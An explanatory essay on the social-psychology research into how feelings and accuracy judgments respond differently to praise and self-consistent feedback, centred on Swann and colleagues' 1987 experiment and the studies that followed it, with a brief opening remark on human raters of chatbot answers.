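# Liking praise and believing consistent feedback: the cognitive-affective crossfire and what it implies for people who rate AI answers

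## What are the two theories of how people take feedback, and where do they disagree?

The cognitive-affective crossfire is social psychologists' name for a conflict between how feedback makes a person feel and whether the person believes it. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as socially awkward might give a short speech and hear from an observer that she seemed confident and is probably at ease with strangers. She would be pleased but wouldn't believe it. If the observer had called her anxious and unsure of herself, she would have felt worse but found the assessment more convincing. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) gave the conflict its name in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, after an experiment that put people in roughly this position. In *The Saboteur Within*, Ashokkumar and Swann quote a participant in a later experiment who liked a flattering evaluation but added, "I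 am not sure that it is, ah, correct, maybe."

The conflict also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers. It is an open question whether those people choose the answer they enjoy or the one they judge accurate.

For decades before the cognitive-affective crossfire was named, psychologists debated two theories of how people react to feedback. One is that people want praise, and the other is that they want others to see them as they see themselves, flaws included.

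A *self-view* is what a person believes about their own traits or worth, such as "I am socially awkward". *Valence* is whether feedback is favourable or unfavourable. *Self-consistent feedback* agrees with the recipient's self-view, whether or not it flatters them. A remark has the same valence for every listener, but whether it is self-consistent depends on the listener's self-view. For example, "you seem nervous around people" is self-consistent for a woman who thinks she is socially awkward, but not for her sister, who thinks she is confident.

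### Self-enhancement

Self-enhancement is the motive to receive favourable evaluations and think well of oneself. William McDougall called self-regard the "master motive" in 1933. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) begins its history of the idea with Gordon Allport, who argued in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. In keeping with this view, people often credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, predict better futures for themselves than for the average person, and claim to be less prone to bias than others. Some theorists hold that the wish for praise routinely overrides any wish for accuracy.

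*Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) compares a simple and a compensatory form of self-enhancement theory. In the simple form, everyone wants praise equally. In the compensatory form, people with negative self-views want praise most and work hardest to win it, because they seldom receive it. The compensatory form therefore predicts that the awkward woman will enjoy the observer's compliment more than her confident sister would.

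The compensatory form has little evidence behind it, although it is intuitive and Swann and colleagues described it in 1987 as the most popular version of the theory. In 1989, Swann, Pelham and Krull surveyed the research and found plenty of support for the simple form, but little sign that people with negative self-views seek praise more strongly than others do. The simple form is therefore the more credible one, and it predicts that the two sisters will like the compliment about equally.

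### Self-consistency and self-verification

Prescott Lecky proposed the rival theory, self-consistency, in 1945. He argued that people's views of themselves let them predict and control their social world, so they think and act in ways that keep those views intact.

Later researchers mostly left lasting self-views out of their explanations. According to Swann and Bosson in *Self and Identity*, social psychologists of the 1960s saw the self as something like an actor's role, which people take on and drop to win approval. Even researchers who studied consistency took this approach, nudging participants into behaviour that made them look deficient and then watching them try to save face. They treated participants as interchangeable, so they had no reason to ask what each one already believed about themselves. Interest in lasting self-views revived only in the 1970s.

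William Swann came to the subject through research on self-fulfilling expectations. He and Mark Snyder had found that people tended to grow aggressive when others expected them to be hostile. But in *Identity Negotiation*, Swann recalls that some participants resisted the labels. In a 1982 experiment, he and Hill had participants play a game with a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers), in which the players took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the confederate remarked that the participant seemed either dominant or submissive. Participants who already saw themselves that way more or less let the remark pass. But self-described dominant people became especially dominant after hearing that they seemed submissive, and self-described submissive people became especially submissive after hearing that they seemed dominant. The submissive participants' reaction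 is the more interesting one because they resisted what is arguably the more flattering label.

Swann's theory of *self-verification*, set out in 1983, holds that people want others to confirm their existing self-views. It is his version of self-consistency theory and draws on Lecky and later writers, especially Secord and Backman. The theory concerns firmly held self-views, so someone with no settled opinion of their singing has little for others to confirm.

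Swann gives two kinds of reason why people protect even a bad opinion of themselves. The epistemic reason is that people use their self-views to make sense of events and decide what to do, so evidence against a firm self-view, even welcome evidence, makes them worry that they don't know themselves after all. The pragmatic reason concerns what other people will expect of them. If the awkward woman's colleagues come to think of her as a natural hostess, they will ask her to host, and she expects that to go badly.

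Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate the need for a stable self with a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. The man's memory loss was so severe that he forgot who he was, did not know how to act towards people and could not keep up relationships. The case supports the claim that people need some stable picture of themselves. It is much weaker support for the claim that they need to keep an unflattering one, because a stable, flattering picture might serve as well. That claim depends mostly on the pragmatic reason, which is that other people will test a flattering picture.

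### Telling the theories apart

The two theories expect most people to prefer the same feedback, as the table shows, so their preferences don't help decide between the theories.

| | Self-enhancement theory (simple form) | Self-verification theory |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a positive self-view | Favourable | Favourable |
| Person with a negative self-view | Favourable | Unfavourable |

A confident person who welcomes a compliment may want praise or may want confirmation of their self-view, and their reaction looks the same either way. The two motives predict different reactions only in people with negative self-views, so a fair test needs four groups. Half of the people with positive self-views and half of those with negative self-views receive favourable feedback, and the rest receive unfavourable feedback.

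Suppose each participant then rates the feedback from 0 to 10, for example on how good it made them feel or how accurate it seemed. Researchers can calculate two numbers from the four group averages. The *valence effect* is the average rating of favourable feedback minus that of unfavourable feedback, and psychologists interpret it as self-enhancement. The *match effect* is the average rating of self-consistent feedback minus that of inconsistent feedback, and they interpret it as self-verification. Here are four invented sets of results.

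| Invented result | Positive self-view, favourable feedback | Positive self-view, unfavourable feedback | Negative self-view, favourable feedback | Negative self-view, unfavourable feedback | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only valence counts | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mostly the match counts | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Both count | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Compensatory craving | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

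In the result where the match counts more than the valence, the two groups that heard praise average 6 and the two that heard criticism average 5, so the valence effect is 1. The self-consistent groups, people with positive self-views who heard praise (8) and people with negative self-views who heard criticism (7), average 7.5. The two inconsistent groups average 3.5, so the match effect is 4.

In statistical terms, the valence effect is the main effect of feedback. The match effect is the interaction between self-view and feedback, meaning that how much people prefer favourable feedback depends on what they think of themselves. Kwang and Swann report both effects for every study they analyse. They concede there is a case for ignoring a main effect when an interaction qualifies it, but they need both to compare the strength of the two motives.

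In the result where both effects appear, people with negative self-views still prefer favourable feedback, by 6 to 4, but the match effect is positive because people with positive self-views prefer it by much more. In general, if *V* is the valence effect and *M* is the match effect, people with positive self-views prefer favourable feedback by *V* + *M*, and people with negative self-views prefer it by *V* − *M*. People with negative self-views therefore prefer criticism only when *M* is larger than *V*. Researchers can find a solid match effect, and will report it as self-verification, even when neither group prefers criticism. Kwang and Swann accept this. Their test is whether the preference for favourable feedback is weaker among people with negative self-views, although they regard an outright reversal as the most straightforward support. The compensatory theory instead implies a stronger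 preference among people with negative self-views, and hence a match effect below zero.

The same algebra reveals a problem with much of the research on self-enhancement. Many researchers gave people favourable or unfavourable feedback without measuring their self-views, found that people preferred the favourable kind, and credited self-enhancement. But Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. The measured preference is then 0.7 × (*V* + *M*) + 0.3 × (*V* − *M*) = *V* + 0.4*M*. If the valence effect is 1 and the match effect is 4, researchers find a preference of 2.6 and attribute all of it to the wish for praise. If the valence effect is zero, they still find a preference of 1.6. The results of these studies might still be pure self-enhancement, but they are ambiguous, and Kwang and Swann count dozens of such studies.

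Their leading example is a 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides, which prominent reviewers had cited as definitive evidence that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. Five of its six studies included no measure of participants' lasting self-views. In the remaining study, the self-enhancement effect was a correlation of .50 and the self-verification effect a correlation of .46 (on this scale 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which is too close to show that either motive is stronger. Swann is not neutral, since self-verification theory is his own, but that doesn't change these figures.

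Researchers must also measure the self-view that the feedback is about. Swann, Pelham and Krull asked 486 undergraduates to rate themselves against their peers on intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. Among students with very low overall self-esteem, 80% claimed at least one strength, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem admitted at least one weakness. A student with low self-esteem may be quite sure that she is a good tennis player, so praise for her backhand fits how she sees herself. A researcher who knew only her overall self-esteem would wrongly class that praise as inconsistent with her self-view.

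Favourable feedback can also fail to match a positive self-view if it is too favourable. Kwang and Swann cite a 1994 study in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who thought either badly or extremely well of them. A person who considers herself fairly clever may not recognise herself when her husband calls her a genius. The four groups are therefore a useful simplification.

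### Shrauger's proposal

Over several decades, researchers ran many experiments on people with negative self-views, the group for whom the two theories make different predictions. Some results favoured self-consistency and others favoured self-enhancement.

In 1975 the psychologist J. Sidney Shrauger reviewed this literature and suggested that which theory the evidence supports depends on what the researcher measures. Studies that measured something close to judgment, such as whether participants thought the feedback described them or how much of it they remembered, tended to support self-consistency. Studies that measured something closer to feeling, such as pleasure or disappointment, tended to support self-enhancement. Both theories could then be right, each about a different kind of reaction. The proposal also makes the awkward woman's response seem ordinary, since she feels what self-enhancement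 theory predicts and judges the observer's accuracy as Lecky would have expected.

Psychologists were slow to accept Shrauger's solution. Swann and colleagues, who set out to test it in 1987, name two shortcomings. Shrauger offered little theory to explain why feelings and judgments should follow different rules. More damagingly, each study he reviewed had measured either feelings or judgments, never both, so his pattern rested on comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways. For example, if the studies of mood happened to use blunt feedback from a stranger, while those of accuracy used careful feedback from a trained assessor, people with negative self-views might dismiss the stranger's criticism and accept the assessor's. A reviewer would then see a split between feeling and judgment when the real difference was the source of the feedback.

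Some measures are also hard to classify as feelings or judgments. Researchers often asked participants how much they liked the person who evaluated them. A participant might like an evaluator for putting her in a good mood or for seeming perceptive, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone. A reviewer who counts liking as a feeling will get a different tally from one who counts it as a judgment.

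To rule out such explanations, researchers had to give the same participants clearly consistent or inconsistent feedback and then measure their feelings and beliefs separately.

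## What happened when feelings and judgments were measured in the same people?

Two teams had tried to test Shrauger's proposal without settling the matter. In 1987, Swann and colleagues reported the experiment needed to test it. They used a dull speech, a one-way mirror and a verdict attributed to a stranger but written beforehand by the researchers.

### The speech and the verdict

At the start of a semester, a large group of students filled in the Texas Social Behavior Inventory, a 16-item questionnaire about social confidence with items such as "I have no doubts about my social competence". Scores can range from 16 to 80. The researchers recruited only students in the bottom fifth, who scored below 51, and the top fifth, who scored above 66. They treated the low scorers as having negative self-views and the high scorers as having positive ones. Of the 106 students who took part, 48 men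 and 58 women, five became suspicious, and the researchers discarded their answers.

An experimenter who did not know the student's score told the student that the study was about first impressions based only on nonverbal behaviour. The student would read a speech aloud while another participant, the evaluator, watched through a soundproof one-way mirror and then wrote an assessment. The speech was a set of unremarkable passages from *The Naked Ape*, Desmond Morris's popular book about humans as animals. Five minutes after the reading, the experimenter brought in a handwritten note.

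Some students read a note saying that they seemed socially self-confident, probably felt at ease around people they didn't know well, and had little doubt of their social competence. The others read that they did not seem very confident, probably felt somewhat anxious around strangers, and had some doubts about their social competence. Both notes ended with the evaluator saying that this was about all he or she could tell. In interviews afterwards, students said they had found the story entirely plausible.

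This design removes the main worry about Shrauger's review, because every student received one of two fixed notes, on the same subject, from the same kind of evaluator. The note also addressed the trait that the questionnaire had measured, in nearly the same words, so the researchers knew whether it matched each student's self-view.

The students then answered two sets of questions, one of which asked for judgments. Five of these questions were about the note's accuracy, such as how far the student agreed with it and how much a stranger could learn from it. Others were about how good the evaluator was at reading people, how much anyone can learn about a person by watching them give a speech, and whether the note reflected the student's own behaviour or the evaluator's personal way of judging.

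The other set measured mood, with a standard checklist for depression, anxiety and hostility. The researchers chose mood because they wanted a fairly pure measure of feeling, whereas a student could answer a question such as "how satisfied are you with this evaluation?" by thinking about whether the evaluation was any good. Half of the students answered the mood questions first and half the judgment questions. Everyone also said how much they thought they would like the evaluator.

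### Believing the criticism and feeling worse for it

The table gives each group's average score. The last two columns show the results of applying the calculation from the earlier invented examples to the published averages, with the four groups weighted equally.

| Measure (possible range) | Positive self-view, favourable | Positive self-view, unfavourable | Negative self-view, favourable | Negative self-view, unfavourable | Valence effect | Match effect |
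|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the note (5–45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Evaluator's competence (4–36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Value of watching a speech as a method (2–18) | 13.71 | 8.22 | 10.92 | 12.15 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Note due to own behaviour (1–9) | 6.86 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 6.63 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Note due to evaluator's way of judging (1–9) | 4.91 | 6.06 | 6.13 | 4.50 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
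| Overall mood, higher is better (0–89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Students with positive self-views thought the favourable note fairly accurate and the unfavourable one almost worthless. They gave the unfavourable note 10.50, or about 2 on each nine-point question. Students with negative self-views gave the unfavourable note 29.22 and the favourable one 20.62. Kwang and Swann regard this reversal as the most straightforward support for self-verification.

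The same students also thought the critical evaluator more competent than the flattering one, and they put the flattering note down to the evaluator's personal way of judging. On the value of the method and the part played by their own behaviour they leaned the same way, but by too little to rule out chance. On all five judgments the match effect was reliable, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large. (It is negative for the evaluator's way of judging because people use that explanation to dismiss a note that doesn't fit.)

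Students were in a better mood after praise than after criticism, by 12.0 points for those with positive self-views and 7.9 points for those with negative self-views. Students with negative self-views who read the unfavourable note found it nearly as accurate as confident students found their praise, but their mood was the worst of the four groups.

The match effect was more than twice the valence effect on accuracy, but the valence effect was nearly five times the match effect on mood. The 15.3-point match effect on accuracy can't be compared with the 10.0-point valence effect on mood because the scales have different lengths.

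Swann and colleagues report no reliable match effect on mood overall, or on depression, anxiety or hostility separately. There may still have been a small effect, because the average difference was 2.1 points in the direction that self-verification theory predicts, and an experiment with about a hundred people can easily miss one. The safer reading is that any influence of the match on mood was small compared with that of praise and criticism.

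The mood scores are also evidence against the compensatory form of self-enhancement theory, which holds that people with negative self-views crave praise most. Whether feedback was praise or criticism made less difference to the mood of students with negative self-views than to that of confident students, and may not have made a reliable difference at all. Swann and colleagues concluded that it might be time to give up the compensatory form and keep the simple one.

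### How much of the variation each effect explains

Swann and colleagues compared the two effects on judgments by reporting each one's share of the "systematic variance". For judgments of accuracy, the match between note and self-view accounted for 88% and the valence of the note for 5%. For the other four judgments, the match accounted for between 56% and 85%, and valence for between 10% and 18%. These are shares of the systematic variance only, so the 88% does not mean that self-views explain 88% of how accurate people find feedback.

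The 88% is a share of only the systematic variation in students' accuracy ratings, the part associated with the note, the self-view, the order of the questions and combinations of these. It excludes the variation among students who had the same kind of self-view and read the same note but gave different ratings.

The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in accuracy ratings each effect explains. An F ratio compares the variation due to an effect with the leftover variation among people in the same position. For accuracy, the F ratio is 75.28 for the match and 17.85 for valence, and the leftover variation is 90 on the same scale. The match therefore accounted for roughly two-fifths of the total variation and valence for roughly a tenth, while about half was leftover. Two-fifths is a large share for a psychology experiment.

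The 5% for valence also looks too low. The ratio of the two F values is about four to one, but the ratio of 88 to 5 is almost eighteen to one. The likely reason is that the groups were unequal in size. Of the 50 students who read the unfavourable note and rated its accuracy, 32 had negative self-views and so tended to believe it. Averaging over students instead of groups therefore raises the average accuracy rating for criticism and shrinks the valence effect from 6.7 points to 3.6. The smaller effect accounts for about 5% of the variation between the four groups, which matches the published figure. This is a reconstruction, because the researchers don't explain their method. They warn that features of the experiment or of the students may have influenced the percentages.

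Kwang and Swann's 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, contains a different discrepancy. It lists this experiment with a correlation of .30 for valence and .28 for the match on judgments, so the two effects look about equal. The usual conversion from an F ratio to a correlation is *r* = √(*F* / (*F* + *d*)), where *d* is the error degrees of freedom, here 90. This gives .41 for valence and .67 for the match on accuracy. Averaging over all five judgments lowers the match figure to about .50, still well above .28. For mood, the formula gives .38 for valence, the same as the listed value. But the meta-analysis lists the match effect on mood as .00, although the group averages put it at 2.1 points. A reader who saw only its tables would underestimate the effect of the match on judgments and miss the small tendency in mood.

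### Two clusters of answers, and one that belongs to both

Group averages don't show whether individual students' answers to the two sets of questions were related. To find out, Swann and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for clusters of answers that rise and fall together. They found one cluster that contained all five judgments and centred on accuracy and competence, and another that contained depression, anxiety and hostility. The correlation between the clusters was only .24 in size. The researchers found this striking because all the answers were self-reports, and people who answer one questionnaire cheerfully or grudgingly tend to answer the next the same way.

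The factor analysis result is less striking given the experiment's design. The researchers gave favorable and unfavorable notes to students with positive and negative self-views. If judgments depend on whether the note matches the student's self-view, and mood depends on whether the note is favorable, answers pooled across these students will fall into two clusters for that reason alone. The factor analysis therefore largely repeats what the group averages already show. It also can't separate feeling from judgment as such, because the judgment questions were about the note, the evaluator and the method, while the mood checklist was about the student.

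Liking for the evaluator was the exception. It was moderately related to both clusters, .49 with judgments and .34 in absolute value with mood. Both groups of students preferred the flattering evaluator, confident students by 5.9 points and students with negative self-views by only 2.9, a reliable difference. Valence accounted for 67% of the systematic variance in liking, and the match between feedback and self-view accounted for 9%. Liking thus drew on both feeling and judgment, as Shrauger had suspected, but mostly on feeling. For students with negative self-views, the critical evaluator's competence partly made up for the unpleasantness of the note.

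### The order of the questions

Students who answered the mood questions straight after reading the note had an average mood score of 65.16 after praise and 50.48 after criticism, a difference of 14.7 points. Among those who answered the judgment questions first, the averages were 61.86 and 56.85, and the difference of 5.0 points was no longer reliable. About two-thirds of the reduction came from higher scores among criticised students, and the rest from lower scores among praised students.

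Depression and hostility showed the same pattern, as did anxiety, though less consistently. The effect on liking for the evaluator also weakened but stayed reliable, perhaps because liking is partly a judgment. The order of the questions did not affect the judgments.

Swann and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the feelings faded. The mood may have worn off while students answered the judgment questions, or the act of judging may have dampened it. They reject a third explanation, that the questions made students notice a clash between what they felt and what they believed, because feelings also faded among confident students, who had no such clash. Those students enjoyed praise and believed it, and disliked criticism and disbelieved it.

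The experiment can't distinguish between the remaining two explanations, because every student who reported mood late had also spent the intervening time making judgments. A third group that spent the same few minutes on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, would have distinguished them. If that group's mood had faded just as much, time would be enough to explain the result.

In either case, the mood result holds mainly for the first few minutes. The valence effect of 10.0 in the table is the average of a large difference among students who reported their mood immediately and a small, uncertain one among those who reported it later. A researcher who had always asked for judgments first might have found no reliable effect of praise and criticism on mood, and concluded that students didn't much care what a stranger thought of them.

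### How far the result reaches

The researchers recruited only from the two ends of the scale, which made the match effect larger than it would be among ordinary students. In the encyclopedia entry *Extreme Groups Designs*, Preacher (2015) explains that selecting extreme scorers gives a researcher more power to detect a relationship but usually inflates standardised measures of its size, such as correlations. He advises against generalising such measures to the population or including them in meta-analyses. Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis included this experiment's correlations.

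The selection also affects the comparison between the two effects, because only the match effect depends on how far apart the two groups' self-views are. In this experiment the groups averaged 70 and 46, 24 points apart. If the researchers had split an unselected class in half, the halves would have averaged roughly 14 points apart. If the match effect grows in proportion to the distance, it would then have been about 9 points for accuracy instead of 15, still larger than the valence effect of about 7, but not by much. That estimate assumes that the students in the middle lie on a straight line between the extremes, and as Preacher points out, a design that leaves out the middle gives no way to check.

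The same selection of extreme groups strengthens the mood result, because it gave the match effect its best chance to appear and the effect was still small.

The "negative" self-views were also not very negative. The low group averaged 46 on a questionnaire with a midpoint of 48. These students saw themselves as socially middling and seemed unsure only in comparison with their classmates, most of whom rated themselves higher. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who think very badly of themselves. They might believe criticism even more readily, but whether it would hurt them more or less is unknown.

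Students on the whole judged praise more accurate than criticism, which would be unexpected if judgments depended only on how well the feedback matched their self-views. Swann and colleagues use this lopsidedness to explain that valence effect, saying that the favourable note fitted confident students very well, while the unfavourable note fitted the others only loosely.

A rough calculation suggests that the lopsided groups could have produced the whole valence effect. Suppose that 48 marks a neutral self-view and that people favour a matching note in proportion to their distance from neutral. Confident students were 22 points above neutral and the others 2 points below, so the confident students' preference should be eleven times as strong. The valence effect would then be about five-sixths of the match effect. The observed valence effect was smaller, at less than half the match effect.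 But a real pull towards believing praise could produce the same pattern, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The match effect on accuracy is also doubtful evidence of a wish for confirmation. Two observers watched the students give their speeches and rated them on traits such as shyness and poise. They rated the confident students as more sociable and self-assured (95.9 against 85.1) and did better than chance at guessing who had high self-esteem. So the self-consistent note was, on average, more accurate. A student who knows she is nervous with strangers and calls a note saying so accurate may simply be answering the question correctly. Her answer fits self-verification theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people judge claims about themselves by what they already know.

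The theory concerns firmly held self-views, so people who are more certain of theirs should care more about whether feedback matches them. Swann and colleagues measured how certain the students were and found that it made no difference to any of their reactions. This may be because nearly all students who score near the ends of a scale are fairly certain. Still, the result counts slightly against the theory, though the rest of the experiment supports it.

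The mood checklist measures depression, anxiety and hostility, which are general states that people can be in without thinking about themselves. It misses feelings about the self, such as pride and shame. Brown and Marshall, in *Self-Esteem and Emotion*, gave 291 students either easy or difficult word puzzles and then asked how proud, pleased with themselves, humiliated and ashamed they felt. Students with low and high self-esteem felt much the same after success, but after failure those with low self-esteem felt much worse about themselves. In a further experiment, self-esteem again predicted how students felt about themselves after failing but did not predict their more general emotions.

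If the same holds for a stranger's verdict, a question about shame might have shown a difference between the two groups in the speech experiment, where the checklist showed little. That difference would also count against self-verification, because the people with the worst opinion of themselves would mind criticism most. But failing a test differs from reading a note about one's manner, and Brown and Marshall's result concerned overall self-esteem, which they measured with a different questionnaire.

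They also doubted the questionnaire that the speech experiment relied on. They gave it to 178 students and found that its scores correlated about as closely with general enthusiasm and energy (.68) as with a standard measure of self-esteem (.65). They concluded that it measures cheerfulness better than self-esteem. This matters less here because the note and the questionnaire both dealt with social confidence. The questionnaire's link to cheerfulness may help explain why the confident students reported a better mood than the others, by about 5 points on average, whichever note they read. A constant difference like that cancels out of both the valence effect and the match effect.

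Finally, the study tested one trait, with one short note, on one occasion. The note was mild and had no consequences. It came from a stranger who claimed to have watched the student read aloud for a few minutes, and whom the student would never have to face again. Criticism from a manager or a spouse carries more information and more risk, and feelings about it may last longer than it takes to fill in a questionnaire. The split between feelings and judgments does, however, extend beyond social confidence. In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, 172 people received good or bad results on an anagram test, and their reactions generally fitted a model in which self-enhancement dominates feelings and self-consistency dominates judgments of accuracy.

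## Why would feelings and judgments follow different rules?

Shrauger gave little explanation of why a person's feelings should respond to praise while their judgments respond to consistency. Swann and colleagues offered an explanation in the discussion of their 1987 experiment. They took it from psychologists such as Robert Zajonc and Seymour Epstein, who had argued a few years earlier that emotion and reasoning are partly separate systems with different functions.

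### Quick feelings and slow comparisons

In this account, the affective system protects people from immediate threats. It has to be quick, so it makes only crude distinctions, such as favourable or unfavourable, and does little to check whether a message is true. The cognitive system assesses truth in several steps. When the socially awkward woman hears that she seemed confident, her cognitive system first classifies the remark as favourable. It then retrieves her beliefs about herself from memory and compares the remark with them. They disagree, so she rejects the remark as a description of herself.

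Searching and comparing take time, so she should feel pleasure before doubt. Whether the remark is kind affects the comparison only by determining whether it agrees with what she already believes. Her confident sister accepts the same compliment only because it fits what she believes about herself.

Swann and colleagues thought their results were a problem for both older theories, self-consistency and self-enhancement. Both assumed "psychological unity", the idea that one higher system resolves conflicts between thoughts, feelings and actions. If such a system existed, students with negative self-views should have either stopped minding the criticism they believed or stopped believing it, but on average they did neither.

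The separation is only partial. People need some thought to have a feeling about a remark, since an insult in a language they don't speak won't hurt them. Swann and colleagues use "cognitive" narrowly, to mean the deliberate, analytical thinking people use to rate how well a remark describes them. They expect reasoning to gain influence over feelings as time passes, which would explain why the mood differences in their experiment faded while the judgments lasted. In their example, a flight attendant turns anger at a drunk and unruly passenger into sympathy by supposing that the passenger's spouse has just died. Cognitive therapists teach their patients a similar technique.

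Resolving the crossfire this way can be harmful. A person with a negative self-view may persuade herself that criticism is desirable because it is trustworthy and predictable. She may then choose friends or a partner who will criticize her, and later become depressed as a result.

If people need an extra step to compare feedback with their self-views, anything that prevents that step should leave them responding only to whether the feedback is positive or negative. The account therefore predicts that distracted or hurried people will prefer praise whatever they think of themselves, and that people with negative self-views will prefer criticism only after they have had a chance to think.

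### Choosing without time to think

Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this prediction in 1990. They asked people with positive and negative self-views to choose between evaluators who had judged them favourably and evaluators who had judged them unfavourably. As before, the test depends on the people with negative self-views.

The researchers limited people's thinking in two ways. First, they made some participants choose an evaluator quickly, and these participants picked the favourable one regardless of their self-views. When participants had time to think, those with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. Second, the researchers had some participants rehearse a phone number while choosing, which used up some of the attention they would need to search their memories. Those with negative self-views then picked the favourable evaluator, whereas participants who weren't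 distracted chose evaluators who saw them as they saw themselves.

Hixon and Swann (1993) concluded that people who can't access their self-views respond only to how positive the feedback is. The results support this, because participants who were rushed or had to remember a phone number chose the favourable evaluator more often. If they had only become careless, their choices should have moved closer to an even split. They therefore seem to have had a preference for praise that didn't depend on consulting their self-views.

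The 1990 studies are weaker evidence about feelings because they measured choices, which are neither moods nor judgments of accuracy. A hurried person may choose the pleasant evaluator because she feels drawn to him, or because "pick the nice one" is a sensible rule when there's no time to think. The order effect in the 1987 experiment doesn't help here either. Students who judged the note straight after reading it already did so by its fit with their self-views, so the comparison must be fairly quick without distraction, and "slow" in this account may mean seconds.

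The phone number's effect has another possible explanation. In *The influence of cognitive load on self-presentation*, Pontari and Schlenker (2000) interviewed extraverts and introverts who had to present themselves as one or the other, while some of them rehearsed an eight-digit number. Rehearsing the number affected only those who played the opposite of their own personality. Pontari and Schlenker suggest that such a task can use up attention people need, but can sometimes help by distracting them from negative thoughts about themselves.

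A woman who usually dwells on her awkwardness might therefore choose the flattering evaluator while rehearsing a number because she has stopped worrying, even though she still knows she is awkward. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people who think moderately well of themselves to choose between an evaluator who agrees with them and one who thinks they are wonderful. If distraction cuts people off from their self-views, more of them should choose the more flattering one while distracted. If distraction only reduces self-criticism, it should make little difference, because these people had little self-criticism to begin with.

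Distraction affects how people judge themselves as well as whom they choose. In *Social threat and cognitive load magnify self-enhancement and attenuate self-deprecation*, Beer, Chester and Hughes studied self-enhancement, the flattering comparisons people make between themselves and others. It increased when participants were mentally busy, which fits the idea that unflattering judgments take more effort. It also increased when the researchers threatened participants' self-esteem. Lack of attention is a less natural explanation for that increase, but people whose self-esteem is threatened have a reason to want a flattering answer. The distraction result also blurs the line between feeling and judgment, because comparing oneself with others is a judgment, and it became more flattering under distraction.

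### Belief without a wish to be confirmed

The 1990 studies don't settle why a person with time to think would prefer a critic. According to self-verification theory, she wants confirmation of her view of herself. A simpler explanation, at least for judgments of accuracy and competence, is that she is drawing ordinary inferences from what she already believes.

Suppose the awkward woman thinks there is a 20% chance she is socially skilled. As far as she knows, the evaluator is equally likely to be competent (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). Imagine she meets 100 such evaluators, 50 of each kind, and that she really is skilled in 20% of these cases.

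The 50 competent evaluators give 13 favourable verdicts. They correctly praise her in 9 of the 10 cases where she is skilled, and wrongly praise her in 4 of the 40 where she isn't. The 50 guessers give 25 favourable verdicts. So 38 evaluators praise her, and 13 of them are competent, which means that when she hears praise she should think the evaluator only 34% likely to be competent. The other 62 criticise her, and 37 of them are competent, so a critic is 60% likely to be competent. Before hearing the verdict, she should have thought any evaluator 50% likely to be competent.

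The same count shows how far she should believe each verdict. The praise is right in 14 of 38 cases (37%) and the criticism in 56 of 62 (90%). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for combining a prior belief with new evidence. She can reach all of these conclusions without caring whether anyone confirms her opinion of herself. The table repeats the calculation for people with other self-views.

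| Her belief that she is skilled | Evaluator competent, after praise | Evaluator competent, after criticism | Praise is right | Criticism is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 63% | 11% | 98% |
| 20% | 34% | 60% | 37% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% | 90% | 37% |

The rows for 20% and 80% are mirror images, so two groups with these self-views would show a match effect and no valence effect, which is roughly what Shrauger saw in studies of judgment. The calculation also applies to the other judgments in the 1987 experiment. If an evaluator is probably guessing, the woman learns more about him than about herself from his note, so she should attribute the note to his way of judging and think less of his method.

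This explanation also fits the 1990 results. A woman who has no attention to spare for her self-view is like someone in the 50% row. She has no reason to think the critic more competent than the flatterer, so she might as well choose the pleasant one. Those studies support the idea that people need attention to use what they know about themselves, but do not show that people also want it confirmed.

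Certainty made no difference in the 1987 experiment, but this also does not help decide between the explanations. Under the inference account, someone who is nearly sure that she is unskilled (the 5% row) should distinguish more sharply between a flatterer and a critic than someone at 20%, so the result is as hard to explain for that account as for self-verification theory.

The inference account has its own difficulty with the students with negative self-views, who scored close to the middle of the questionnaire's scale. If a middle score meant a 50% chance of being socially confident, they should have believed the two notes about equally. Perhaps they knew they were less confident than most of their classmates and considered this when they read the note.

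### Evidence that people want confirmation

Swann accepts much of the inference account. In *Identity Negotiation* he writes that people rely on self-consistent feedback partly because they generally find evidence that fits their beliefs more trustworthy and easier to process. But he adds that they would want such feedback even if they didn't find it especially informative, because they want their self-views to stay stable. The two accounts disagree only about this wish for stability, and evidence for it has to come from cases where inference alone would lead people to act differently.

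In one such case, Swann and Read found in 1981 that people expected to learn more about themselves from information that confirmed their self-views than from information that contradicted them. In the example above, praise raises the woman's estimate that she is skilled from 20% to 37%, and criticism lowers it from 20% to 10%. If learning means changing one's mind, she should therefore expect to learn more from praise. But participants may have meant only that they would trust the confirming information more.

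Swann and Read also studied attention by having people who saw themselves as likable or dislikable read statements that another person had supposedly made about them. The statements were vague enough to apply to anyone. Participants read for longer when they expected the statements to agree with their self-views, so those who thought themselves dislikable spent longer on what they expected to be criticism. Someone who wanted to find out whether she was wrong about herself would have had at least as much reason to study what she expected to be praise. But people can also spend longer on something because they find it believable, even if they don't particularly want it confirmed.

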